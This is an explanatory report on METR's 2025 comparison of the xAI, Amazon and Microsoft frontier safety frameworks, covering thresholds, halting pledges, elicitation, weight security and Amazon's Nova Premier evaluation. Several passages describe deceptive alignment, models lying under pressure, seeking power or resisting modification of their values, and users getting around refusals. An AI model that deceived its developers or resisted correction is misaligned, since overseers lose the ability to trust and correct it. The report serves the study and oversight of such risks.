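# METR's 2025 comparison of the xAI, Amazon and Microsoft frontier safety frameworks

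## The Seoul commitments, the three frameworks and METR's report

A frontier safety framework is a set of rules that an AI company publishes for testing its most capable models for severe risks and responding to the results. A typical risk is that a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon. METR, a nonprofit research organisation that evaluates AI models, says it introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework in September of that year. By March 2025, twelve companies had one. METR calls them frontier AI safety policies, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares all twelve in its March 2025 revision. This report is mainly about that revision, particularly its entries for xAI, Amazon and Microsoft.

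### What the companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, as well as three companies that already had frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is a plain-text archive copy of the full wording.

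Each signatory agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Eight numbered paragraphs set out the details. Under paragraph I, a company assesses the risks of a model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Under paragraph II, it sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and it monitors how close its models are to crossing them. A company may define a threshold by what the model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which the model is used, as long as someone can assess whether a model has crossed it. The company should also explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations.

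Paragraph III covers safeguards, which are measures to prevent misuse of a model's dangerous abilities. They include changes to the model's behaviour and security for its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Paragraph IV contains the strongest promise. A company continues to develop or deploy a model only if the risk remaining after mitigation would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can keep the risk that low, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This kind of commitment is a halting condition. In the remaining paragraphs, the company commits to keep improving its methods (V), assign roles, responsibilities and resources (VI), report publicly on how it implements the commitments (VII), and explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments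 and academics take part in assessing its risks (VIII).

Those last three words are typical of how much room the text leaves. A company that involves no outsiders can satisfy paragraph VIII by saying so. The company also chooses its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", so the strength of its pledge to halt depends on where it sets them. The pledge is also not legally binding, as AWSInsider's *Amazon Joins Microsoft, Google in Putting Limits on Its AI Tech* pointed out a week after the summit. In the same article, Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, agrees that companies should be open about how they manage the risks of frontier models.

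The UK government last updated its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, adding organisations to the list of signatories. METR counts four additions, for a total of twenty. METR's undated web index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists twelve companies with a framework, including xAI, Amazon and Microsoft, and six signatories without one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The other two signatories are IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

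### The three frameworks

All three texts date from around the Paris summit, but the exact days of publication are hard to establish. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) bears the label "Version 1 (February 2025)" and no day. Microsoft traces it to the Seoul commitments and calls it a first version that it expects to revise significantly. (It has since issued another edition, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), in February 2026.) The company tracks three abilities in its most advanced models:

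- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the field abbreviates to CBRN;
- offensive cyberoperations;
- "advanced autonomy", meaning the ability to complete expert-level tasks without a human, AI research included.

Microsoft rates a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical for each of them. Less capable models do not go through this procedure and fall under the company's general AI governance programme.

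Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* has no date in the text. The name of the file that METR links to ends in "2-7-final-2-9", which looks like 7 and 9 February, though a file name is weak evidence of a publication date. Amazon says the framework is consistent with its endorsement of the Seoul commitments and calls it "a living document". The framework's central commitment is not to deploy models that exceed specified risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards.

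The general term for such a line is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a company says stronger protections are needed. Amazon calls its thresholds Critical Capability Thresholds and sets one each for CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research and development. In automated research, a model does the work of AI researchers, which Amazon worries could speed up the creation of models that are dangerous in other ways. For weapons and cyberattacks, Amazon measures the danger by uplift, the extra help a model gives beyond what someone could already get from an internet search or other existing tools. Researchers can measure uplift in a controlled trial by comparing what one group of people manages to do with the model to what another group manages without it.

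xAI published a draft, and its status is the oddest of the three. There are two versions of the *Risk Management Framework (Draft)*, one with 10 February 2025 in its file name and one with 20 February. In both, xAI describes the text as a first draft that it expects to apply to "future models not currently in development", with an updated version to come within three months. The name Grok, which the public knows as xAI's existing model, stands in the draft for those future systems only. Taken literally, then, the draft put no obligation on any Grok model that xAI had already released or was building in February 2025. The Seoul commitments contain no exemption for current models; they cover whatever counts as frontier AI, defined as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. xAI was a signatory, but nowhere in the draft does it mention Seoul.

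xAI's framework divides risks into malicious use and loss of control, where developers can no longer control a model's behaviour. For malicious use, it focuses on requests that carry a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of causing more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure.

The two drafts are almost word for word the same, with one substantive difference. In the 10 February draft, xAI allowed Grok to answer such requests only for vetted, highly trusted users, such as safety auditors. In the 20 February draft, which METR links to, xAI added an exception for information that is already "readily and easily available, including by an internet search", so Grok would refuse fewer requests. The exception also brings xAI closer to Amazon, which judges danger by what a model adds to existing sources.

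### METR's report and its versions

METR first published its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in August 2024. It covered the three companies that had detailed frameworks before the Seoul summit: Anthropic (Responsible Scaling Policy), OpenAI (Preparedness Framework) and Google DeepMind (Frontier Safety Framework). METR aimed to describe what the three frameworks had in common and to print the relevant excerpts. It updated the text in November 2024.

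In March 2025 METR had twelve frameworks to work with, and it instead checked whether the nine additional companies had the components it had already found in the first three. METR drew its list of elements from what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared, so those three have every element in the March table almost by definition. The marks are more informative for Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, whose frameworks were not used to make the list. The list also leaves out any good idea that a later company had and the first three lacked.

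METR revised the report again in December 2025. This edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the same twelve companies but uses newer versions of several frameworks, including xAI's, and changes some of the marks. It also adds passages from the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act and from California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework. The March revision compares the newcomers with the beta version of OpenAI's framework and version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's. These frameworks quickly become outdated. METR's *Published company policies*, the current form of its index, lists versions of Anthropic's policy from 1.0 to 3.4.

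Much of the summary in the March text still describes the 2024 findings and even refers to "all three policies". A reader who skips the introduction could think those paragraphs describe all twelve. For example, according to the summary, the policies set conditions for halting both development and deployment, but the table shows that some companies have only one of these conditions or neither. The table is more reliable where it differs from the summary.

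### The nine elements

METR uses "common element" to mean one of nine components that it looks for in every framework. The table below gives METR's definitions in plainer words. Its last column lists the closest paragraph of the Seoul commitments for each element. These matches are inferred from the two texts and are not part of METR's definitions.

| Element | What METR looks for | Nearest Seoul paragraph |
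|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards | II |
| Model weight security | Measures that keep unauthorised people from getting at the weights | III |
| Deployment mitigations | Limits on access, and changes to the model, that prevent misuse of its dangerous abilities | III |
| Conditions for halting deployment | A commitment to stop deploying a model if dangerous abilities emerge before the safeguards are ready | IV |
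| Conditions for halting development | A commitment to stop developing a model in the same situation | IV |
| Full capability elicitation | An intention to test in a way that does not underestimate what the model can do | None |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | Concrete timelines for when and how often the company must test | I |
| Accountability | An intention to set up internal and external oversight of how the company carries out its policy | VI, VIII |
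| Updating over time | An intention to revise the policy periodically, with a procedure for doing so | V |

METR splits the Seoul halting pledge into halting development and halting deployment. The distinction matters because a company that holds back a release may still keep training the model and store it on its own servers, where someone could steal the weights. xAI, Amazon and Microsoft differ on this point.

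Capability elicitation goes beyond anything in the Seoul text. It means trying during testing to bring out everything a model can do, for example by training it further on the task or connecting it to tools. Without that effort, a model can score below a threshold it is able to reach, and the company can release it in good faith.

The definitions also vary in strictness. METR requires a commitment for the two halting elements and concrete timelines for test schedules, but an intention is enough for elicitation, accountability and updating. The same mark in the table can therefore indicate a commitment in one row and only an intention in another.

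### How METR marks a framework, and where METR stands

For each element, METR lists the companies whose frameworks contain it, and a company missing from the list lacks the element. METR does not give grades or partial marks, or rank the companies. It then quotes the passages on each element, company by company, usually with a page number and a link. The report's introduction gives no rule for borderline cases, so the quoted passages are the only guide to why a company was listed.

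METR can mark an element as present in two frameworks whose commitments differ greatly. For the element of updating, it quotes one sentence from Naver, the South Korean internet company, saying essentially that it will update its framework continuously. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, commits to an annual external review and specifies who proposes changes and who approves them. METR counts the element as present in both. It also warns that some of the policies differ substantially, and notes that xAI and Magic, a developer of coding models, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others.

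METR says all these policies aim to keep risk at "an acceptable level", and adds in a footnote that there is no consensus or clear framework for determining that level. Microsoft uses the same phrase and in practice equates it with a rating of low or medium after mitigation, on its own scale. METR's table can show that a company has set a limit, but by METR's own account there is no agreed way to test whether that limit is right.

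METR states on its index that listing the frameworks "should not be considered an endorsement of their substance" and that it hopes to enable comparison and critique. In the December edition, it calls the report descriptive rather than prescriptive and concedes that, where a company's policy seems to fall short of a legal requirement, METR may have overlooked a relevant passage.

METR is also involved in developing such frameworks. It introduced the concept, writes example frameworks and offers support to companies considering one. Amazon thanks METR by name for feedback during the development of its framework, but doesn't say what the feedback was or how much of it Amazon adopted. METR therefore catalogued a framework on which it had already commented. This conflict of interest would matter more if METR had graded the frameworks, but it did not, and readers who doubt an entry for Amazon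 can check it against Amazon's own text.

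## Which of METR's nine elements each framework contains

In its March 2025 table, METR lists Microsoft under all nine elements, Amazon under eight and xAI under five. These totals come from counting the table's rows and are not scores METR assigned.

| Element | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
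| Model weight security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deployment mitigations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Full capability elicitation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Updating over time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
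| Number of elements | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 |

Among the nine companies that METR added in March, only G42 has as many elements as Microsoft. Meta and Amazon have eight each, Magic has seven, Naver and xAI have five each, and Cohere and Nvidia have three each. Naver's five differ greatly from xAI's. xAI has capability thresholds, which Naver lacks, but no condition for halting deployment, which Naver has.

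xAI's five elements mostly concern what it plans to measure, when it will do so and which protections it might use. The missing four concern how hard it tries to bring out a model's abilities, what it does if the safeguards are inadequate, and who answers for the result.

### What each company does when safeguards fall short

The UK government wrote in its press release on the Seoul commitments that the pledge to halt applies only in "the most extreme circumstances". The pledge covers both development and deployment.

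Microsoft says in one sentence that it will pause both development and deployment if it identifies a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", until mitigation practices have caught up. The preceding passage requires a rating of low or medium when a model is tested again after mitigation, so "sufficiently" presumably means reaching one of those ratings. Microsoft also runs early tests during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, and notes that this leaves room for a pause. Of the three companies, Microsoft comes closest to what the signatories promised in Seoul.

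Microsoft's condition looks stricter than OpenAI's in one respect. In the beta framework that METR quotes, OpenAI would deploy a model only if its risk after mitigation was medium or lower, but could keep developing a model rated high. Microsoft would apparently have to stop both deployment and development at high. The comparison is rough because each company defines its own ratings. OpenAI and Anthropic also explain more fully what stopping means. OpenAI exempts work that makes a model safer. Anthropic promised to monitor a model's abilities during pre-training, to pause training if they matched those of a model it could not yet secure, and to delete the weights if no interim measure was good enough. Microsoft doesn't specify which work would stop, or whether the pause would apply to one model or several.

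If a model meets or exceeds a threshold, Amazon commits not to deploy it until safeguards adequately reduce the risk. Amazon also tests models during training. If it found then that a model had crossed a threshold, it would add safety and security measures, but it does not commit to stopping training. Its framework therefore meets only the deployment part of the Seoul pledge, which also covers development.

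One argument for Amazon's approach is that two of its three thresholds concern outsiders who use a model to build weapons or attack computer systems. These people can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it, so good security would prevent much of the harm that halting development would prevent. But security may lag behind a model's abilities, and METR points out that developers can detect and address some risks only during training. One such risk is deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share its developers' goals when observed but secretly pursues its own.

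The case is weakest for Amazon's third threshold, automated AI research. A model that can replace human researchers is most useful, and possibly most dangerous, inside the company that built it. In the overview of its framework, Amazon promises specifically to hold back a model from *public* deployment. The text does not clearly prevent Amazon's own researchers from using such a model before the safeguards are adequate.

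xAI has neither condition in its February draft. The closest it comes is to call its safeguards adequate only if Grok's scores on the relevant benchmarks stay within stated thresholds, which it had not yet fixed. It also intends to build adequate safeguards into Grok before general release. A reader could put these two statements together and infer that xAI would hold back a model that missed the thresholds, but xAI never states this. Instead, it goes on to describe an exception: the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks on a particular benchmark. Its example is a model with a high risk of misuse in cyberattacks that would nevertheless help defenders more than attackers.

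The example is plausible, since finding a security flaw takes the same skill whether someone wants to repair it or exploit it. But the Seoul text has no exception for benefits, and xAI allows the release of a model whose risk is above the threshold. So the draft does not meet the pledge on deployment and contains no promise on development.

Two other passages in xAI's draft are stronger. For loss of control, xAI intends to have safeguards in place before "broad internal or external deployment", so it considers use within the company, which Amazon does not clearly do. xAI also wrote that it would temporarily shut down a system completely if letting it run would materially and unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe. This applies to an emergency with a system already in operation, while the halting conditions METR looks for are supposed to apply earlier, when a company finds a dangerous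 ability and has no adequate safeguard for it.

### Entries that could have gone the other way

METR defines the elements on halting deployment and halting development as commitments, but under both it counts a Google DeepMind passage that makes no commitment. If a model reaches an alert threshold and the available mitigations may be insufficient, Google DeepMind's response plan "may involve" putting deployment or further development on hold. METR does not count xAI's stated intention to have adequate safeguards before release under either element, and quotes it only under deployment mitigations.

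METR may count a passage only if the company mentions stopping, which would explain why it left xAI out. Google DeepMind mentions a hold, while xAI describes only what it intends to do before a release. Magic's entries fit this explanation. METR lists Magic under halting development, where Magic mentions pausing, but not under halting deployment, although Magic promised sufficient protective measures before it would publicly deploy models beyond the current frontier in coding. METR therefore treated xAI no worse than Magic when it left xAI out.

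A framework can mention a halt without committing to one, so the counts depend on how strictly one reads METR's definition. On a strict reading, Google DeepMind would lose both halting elements and have seven, one fewer than Amazon. On a generous reading, xAI would gain the condition for halting deployment.

Two more of xAI's entries are debatable. For evaluation timing, METR looks for concrete timelines of when and how often a company must test. It lists xAI based on one sentence, in which xAI says it intends to evaluate future models before public deployment but does not say how often. For accountability, METR requires only an intention to set up internal and external oversight. xAI had written that it intended to appoint "risk owners" for particular dangers, and that it might give outside testers and government agencies unredacted information, but METR did not list xAI for this element.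 xAI could have four to seven elements, depending on how strictly one reads the passages on release, timing and accountability. Microsoft's nine depend much less on interpretation.

### Bringing out a model's full abilities

Companies usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Such a model may score poorly on a test of weapons knowledge only because it refuses to answer, and then give the same information to a user who gets around the refusals. One remedy METR describes is to remove the refusals through further training before the test.

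Microsoft names its elicitation techniques, which include fine-tuning the model to improve the ability under test, optimising prompts, connecting the model to tools and having several AI agents work together. It also says elicitation effort should correspond to the resources of the attackers it is worried about, which gives testers a standard for how hard to try.

Amazon gives much less detail. METR lists Amazon because it conducts "maximal capability evaluations" to find the limits of a model's dangerous abilities. Amazon names the kinds of tests it uses, including automated benchmarks, attacks by expert testers and controlled trials of uplift, but doesn't say how it prepares the model for them. It plans a separate "safeguards evaluation" afterwards to check whether the protections work. This suggests that the earlier test measures the model without those protections, though Amazon doesn't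 say so.

Amazon's entry is fair, since METR requires only an intention for this element. The three older frameworks also vary in detail. Anthropic tests models without the safety training that could hide their abilities, and OpenAI tests versions trained for a particular kind of misuse with no mitigations in place. Google DeepMind's passage is closer to Amazon's. Google DeepMind seeks to give the model "appropriate scaffolding" (surrounding software that helps it carry out tasks) and other unspecified improvements.

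Omitting elicitation matters more for xAI than it would for most companies because xAI relies so heavily on benchmark scores. xAI says the benchmarks could measure both Grok's dangerous abilities and its resistance to helping with violence, so a low score could mean either that Grok lacks the knowledge or that it refused to share it. Only a lack of knowledge would be reassuring if someone stole the weights and removed the refusals. xAI does promise to have internal and external teams attack Grok's safeguards, which would show how easily users can get past them but not necessarily how much Grok can do once they have.

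### Which threats the frameworks cover

A framework can contain all nine elements and still leave out an important danger, so METR has a second table of the threats each framework covers. The March entries for the six companies compared here are below.

| Company | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Other threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes, under model autonomy | Persuasion, autonomous replication |
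| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deceptive alignment |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes, under advanced autonomy | Other forms of advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | Loss of control |

Microsoft and Amazon cover the three threats that METR finds most common. Both covered more of them than Anthropic, whose framework METR did not list as covering cyberattacks until the December edition. xAI's framework has no category for automated AI research. It mentions the subject only in saying that xAI may publish the share of its own code that Grok writes, and it sets no level at which that share would become a concern and plans no response.

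xAI is the only one of the three newcomers that treats loss of control as a threat in its own right. The nearest entry among the older frameworks is Google DeepMind's deceptive alignment. xAI proposes to test whether Grok lies under pressure, and whether it values gaining power, spreading similar AI systems or protecting its own values from modification. These questions go beyond misuse by people, which is the main concern of Amazon's framework. xAI concedes, though, that its plans for evaluating and reducing this risk "are not yet fully developed".

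In 2025, Microsoft deliberately left more speculative abilities to research. A year later, it added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list, but without the low-to-critical levels it has for the other three items. It is still working out how to test for them before deployment and how much risk to accept. METR's second table lists the threats named in each framework, and a company can appear there without having a usable threshold for each threat.

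### What changed in METR's December 2025 edition

In the December edition, METR leaves every entry for Microsoft and Amazon unchanged. For xAI, it adds conditions for halting deployment and accountability and removes evaluation timing, which raises the total from five to six. xAI's framework still lacks elicitation and conditions for halting development.

The new entry for halting deployment comes from xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), last updated on 20 August. xAI no longer calls it a draft, and it now has "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment". One criterion, as METR quotes it, is that the model answers fewer than one in twenty restricted queries about biology and chemistry. The other is that it is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's neutral answers with those it gives under pressure to lie.

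These criteria are closer to a halting condition than anything in the February draft, because xAI has tied deployment to numbers. By xAI's own standard, a model that misses them is too risky to deploy. But xAI doesn't explicitly promise in the quoted passages to withhold such a model, and the lack of that promise seems to be why xAI was missing from this row in March.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the more basic objection that the thresholds are "near-meaningless" and that meeting them is little evidence of safety. It also criticizes xAI for not disclosing whether it had met its misuse threshold. The objection to the thresholds is strongest for MASK, where a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. METR's entry can still be correct, because it records only that a condition exists.

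It is harder to explain xAI's gaining the accountability element as the result of an improvement in the text. The passage METR quotes about risk owners closely resembles the one in the February draft, except that xAI now says it follows the practice, where before it only intended to. The commitments that follow are weaker. In February, xAI wrote that it *would* immediately notify law enforcement of an imminent threat and *would* shut down a system that made a catastrophe materially more likely, which was xAI's clearest promise to stop a running system. In the version METR quotes in December, xAI says that it *may* do these things.

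METR gives no reason for removing xAI from the row on evaluation timing. It may have applied its definition more strictly there, but it was generous elsewhere. It added Nvidia to the companies with a condition for halting development, based on a sentence that mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" without defining when a pause would be necessary. One extra element for xAI is therefore weak evidence that its framework improved overall.

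METR's December entries for xAI also went out of date almost immediately. On 31 December, xAI (2025) issued a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* organised around a model's vulnerability to abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and dual-use abilities. xAI (2026) followed it with an edition dated 30 June 2026.

The three older frameworks have also changed. For Google DeepMind, METR now quotes examples of when the company would consider a risk acceptable, instead of the sentence about what a response plan "may involve". In one example, the benefits of openly releasing a model's weights could outweigh the risks, which resembles the exception in xAI's draft. OpenAI's leadership can accept "any residual risks" when deciding on deployment, although OpenAI also says it will halt development of models with critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards.

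Anthropic has since made a larger change by dropping its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards are inadequate. METR's December edition quotes version 2.2 of the policy, which still contains the pledge. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, removed it. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The March 2025 table thus compares the newcomers with a commitment that Anthropic has given up. Microsoft revised its framework in the same month as Anthropic and kept its sentence on pausing development and deployment word for word, with no exception for what competitors do.

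## How precise the thresholds, safeguards and test schedules are

METR lists Microsoft, Amazon and xAI as all having capability thresholds, but Microsoft describes four levels of ability in words, Amazon describes one, and xAI uses test scores. CBRN weapons offer the best comparison because all three companies cover them and METR quotes the relevant passages.

### Thresholds described in words

Microsoft rates a model by whom it could help and with what:

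- **Low:** the model doesn't respond to questions about CBRN attacks, or gives only public information.
- **Medium:** it gives some help to an expert with a PhD who wants to develop a known threat.
- **High:** it gives meaningful uplift to an expert working on a novel threat, or to someone with, for example, a STEM education working on a known one.
- **Critical:** it gives an expert meaningful uplift with a highly dangerous novel threat, or significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person working on a known one.

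The line that matters for release is between medium and high, as Microsoft confirms in its entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

Amazon has a single threshold, which a model crosses if its instruction would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". This is a demanding test because the non-expert has to succeed reliably and deploy the weapon as well as produce it. The threshold also leaves out experts, so a model that helped a trained biologist design a new pathogen might not cross it, though it would be high or critical on Microsoft's scale. OpenAI's levels cover both experts and non-experts, and Anthropic has a separate threshold for help to state weapons programmes.

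Neither Microsoft nor Amazon says how much uplift counts as "meaningful" or "material". The version of Anthropic's framework that METR quotes is more specific. It compares what attackers could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming they have funding, up to a year and no initial expertise. Amazon compares the model with "other publicly available research or tools", a baseline that changes over time. Amazon doesn't say whether other companies' chatbots count as public tools. If they do, each stronger chatbot makes it harder for an Amazon model to cross the threshold. The choice of baseline is an open question for the whole industry, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

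### xAI's test scores

For malicious use, xAI proposed thresholds on six benchmarks in its February draft. It wrote each threshold as "X%" with an example and left the actual choice of benchmarks and numbers to a future version.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Example threshold | Reference score in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology lab skills | 15% | 22.1% for expert virologists, 35.4% for the best language models of January 2025 |
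| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous biological knowledge, by proxy | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
| ProtocolQA | Repairing altered lab protocols | 50% | 79% for human experts |
| BioLP-bench | Finding the mistake in a lab protocol | 20% | 38.4% for the average expert |
| Cybench | Professional-level hacking challenges | 30% | 35% for the leading model of 2024 |
| WMDP-Cyber | Hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, by proxy | 50% | 55.3% for GPT-4 |

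Every example threshold is below its reference score, so the limits look strict. How strict they are depends on whether xAI measures the scores with Grok's safeguards on, which it never states outright. It probably intends to, because it considers safeguards adequate only if Grok's scores stay within the thresholds, and a score can test the safeguards only if they are running.

Suppose a future Grok scored 82.2% on WMDP-Bio without safeguards, as GPT-4 did. Under xAI's rule, its safeguards would be inadequate unless they lowered the score by 17 points, to the 65% threshold. If refusals count as wrong answers, the model could pass while still correctly answering almost four-fifths of the hazardous questions it knew. The virology threshold is tougher. A model as good as the best ones of January 2025 would have to lose more than half of its correct answers to get from 35.4% down to 15%.

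If xAI instead meant the model without safeguards, 65% would be a limit on what Grok may know. GPT-4, a model from 2023, was already well over that limit, and xAI could hardly have built a competitive model under it without deliberately removing the knowledge. Depending on which version of the model xAI meant, 65% could be a fairly loose limit on harmful answers or a limit that most leading models would exceed.

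The test conditions are also unclear. The reference score for Cybench allows ten attempts at each challenge, and xAI doesn't say how many Grok would get. xAI also describes BioLP-bench as open-ended in the text but multiple-choice in the table, which matters because guessing helps much more with multiple-choice questions. Even a well-specified score on laboratory questions wouldn't show whether someone could build a weapon with the model's help. Amazon's threshold is vague about degree, but it describes the outcome Amazon wants to prevent, so experts can argue about whether a model has reached the threshold.

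Numerical thresholds on public benchmarks are much easier to check, because anyone with access to the model can run the tests. Judging whether a model has reached Amazon's threshold takes specialists and a good deal of interpretation. If xAI had fixed the percentages and the test conditions, its thresholds would have been the easiest of the three to check.

### The thresholds xAI fixed in August 2025

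xAI set only two numbers in its August version, the limits on restricted queries (one in twenty) and on dishonesty under MASK (one in two, the figure that the draft gave as an example). xAI still uses WMDP, the Virology Capabilities Test, BioLP-bench and Cybench, but without a cut-off for any of them. It says it plans to add more thresholds.

The limit on restricted queries removes the doubt about safeguards, since it measures how often harmful questions get past them. xAI also lists the five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon that its filters cover: planning, getting round supply controls, obtaining materials, understanding the theory, and carrying out the laboratory methods. But the benchmark is internal, developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, so outsiders can't repeat the test as they could with WMDP.

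Both numbers also measure a model's behaviour rather than its ability. A much more capable Grok would still pass if its filters worked, and the added capability would not require xAI to strengthen anything. METR nevertheless kept xAI under capability thresholds in its December edition. xAI sets no number for cyberattacks. It relies on training and instructing its models to refuse, on the grounds that outside assessors found them less capable than a human professional.

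Grok 4 came out in July 2025, a month before this version. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that Grok 4's cyber abilities exceeded the thresholds in the draft, which xAI then removed. xAI probably didn't break any commitment, though the timing looks bad. The draft's figures were only examples, and xAI had excluded models already in development.

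### Protecting the weights and the deployed model

xAI's draft has one sentence on security. xAI intends to have standards "sufficient to prevent Grok from being stolen by a motivated non-state actor". In August, xAI changed the intention into a claim that it had implemented such standards. It also added protection against distillation, where someone collects a model's outputs on a large scale and uses them to train a copy. It still doesn't list the measures that protect the weights.

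Amazon does almost the reverse. It describes its current practices over several pages but doesn't say what kind of attacker they should be able to stop. Amazon encrypts model data with AES-256 GCM, requires engineers to have a hardware security token and belong to the right permission group to work with a model, and uses mathematical proofs to check some critical security software. It calls these practices a baseline for more advanced security that it is still designing for models at its thresholds. It doesn't say how much stronger the protection must be for a model that could help an amateur build a weapon.

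Microsoft sets stronger security measures for models with higher risk levels. Google DeepMind similarly matches its capability thresholds to security levels from RAND, a research organisation. RAND defined each level by the strength of the attacker it should withstand, so outsiders could, in principle, audit the company against these levels.

Stelling and colleagues give Amazon 74% for its description of security measures, the highest score among the twelve companies. Microsoft gets 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, and xAI zero. The researchers score the required strength of protection separately, and Google DeepMind gets 75% on that measure for its use of RAND's levels. Amazon's 74% therefore reflects the detail in its description and doesn't show that its security measures would be enough for a dangerous model.

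The safeguards against misuse are less precise at all three companies. xAI lists examples that it "may potentially utilize", such as refusal training, filters on what users ask and what Grok answers, and "circuit breakers", which interrupt the internal activity that leads to a hazardous answer. It also considers reserving some functions for trusted users. Amazon says it already removes risky material from training data, trains models to behave safely, filters inputs and outputs, and makes models harder for customers to retrain for harmful purposes. Stelling and colleagues found that all three companies list such measures without specifying which apply at each level of capability.

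Stelling and colleagues also report that no company sets a measurable threshold for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them. This seems to conflict with xAI's August framework, which they assessed and which sets a measurable limit of fewer than one in twenty restricted queries answered.

### When the companies test

Microsoft retests its models at least every six months to assess progress in "post-training capability enhancements ...", as quoted by Stelling and colleagues. Regular retests can detect whether a released model has become more dangerous because people have found better ways to use it or connected it to better software, even if its weights haven't changed.

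Amazon tests models during training, though it doesn't say how often, and again before deployment. It also retests before any major update that could meaningfully increase a model's abilities, but better tools from elsewhere would not trigger a retest. xAI mentions only tests before public deployment, so it could train a model and use it internally for months before testing it.

Anthropic's schedule, as METR quoted it in March 2025, requires a new assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute. This measure combines the computing power used in training with improvements in methods, so a company can't avoid the trigger by training more efficiently. Anthropic also has a time-based trigger, and Stelling and colleagues give it 100% for having both. A company that tests only every six months could miss a sudden jump between tests, while one that looks only at compute could miss gradual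 improvements to a model it has already trained. Microsoft has the most definite schedule of the three newcomers, but its six-month rule covers only the gradual improvements.

### How Amazon applied its thresholds to Nova Premier

In July 2025, Amazon published a detailed example of its framework in use, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) tested Nova Premier, then the company's most capable model, against all three thresholds and concluded that it was safe to release. They also compared it with its predecessor, Nova Pro.

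| Benchmark | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | xAI's example threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 82% | 84% | 65% |
| WMDP-Chem | 63% | 66% | None |
| ProtocolQA | 34% | 48% | 50% |
| BioLP-bench | 10% | 23% | 20% |

Nova Premier would have missed two of the three biology thresholds that xAI gave as examples and narrowly met the other. The comparison is rough because the two companies may not have scored the tests the same way, but it shows how much the verdict depends on the kind of threshold. Amazon published no score at which it would have judged the model too dangerous, so outsiders can't tell how close Nova Premier came to that judgment.

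The firm Nemesys Insights asked Nova Premier 120 questions on biology and delivery systems, and three experts scored each answer. The model refused 17% of the questions and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the remaining 78 directly, including 44 that experts had marked as questions it should definitely not answer. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's CBRN threshold.

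This conclusion is consistent with Amazon's definition, since accurate answers alone don't enable an amateur to make and deploy a weapon. But there is little evidence for it. Krishna and colleagues call the analysis limited and exploratory, and they report no controlled trial of uplift for CBRN, though Amazon's framework lists that method. The results also reflect poorly on the safeguards, because the model answered many of the most dangerous questions.

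Nova Premier showed more knowledge of cyberattacks than Nova Pro but was no better at solving forty practical hacking challenges. In one challenge, it found a way to attack the system, but Amazon's content filters blocked it before it produced the final exploit. The low score therefore partly reflects the safeguards. Amazon's framework separates the capability test from the safeguards test, but Amazon seems to have mixed the two here.

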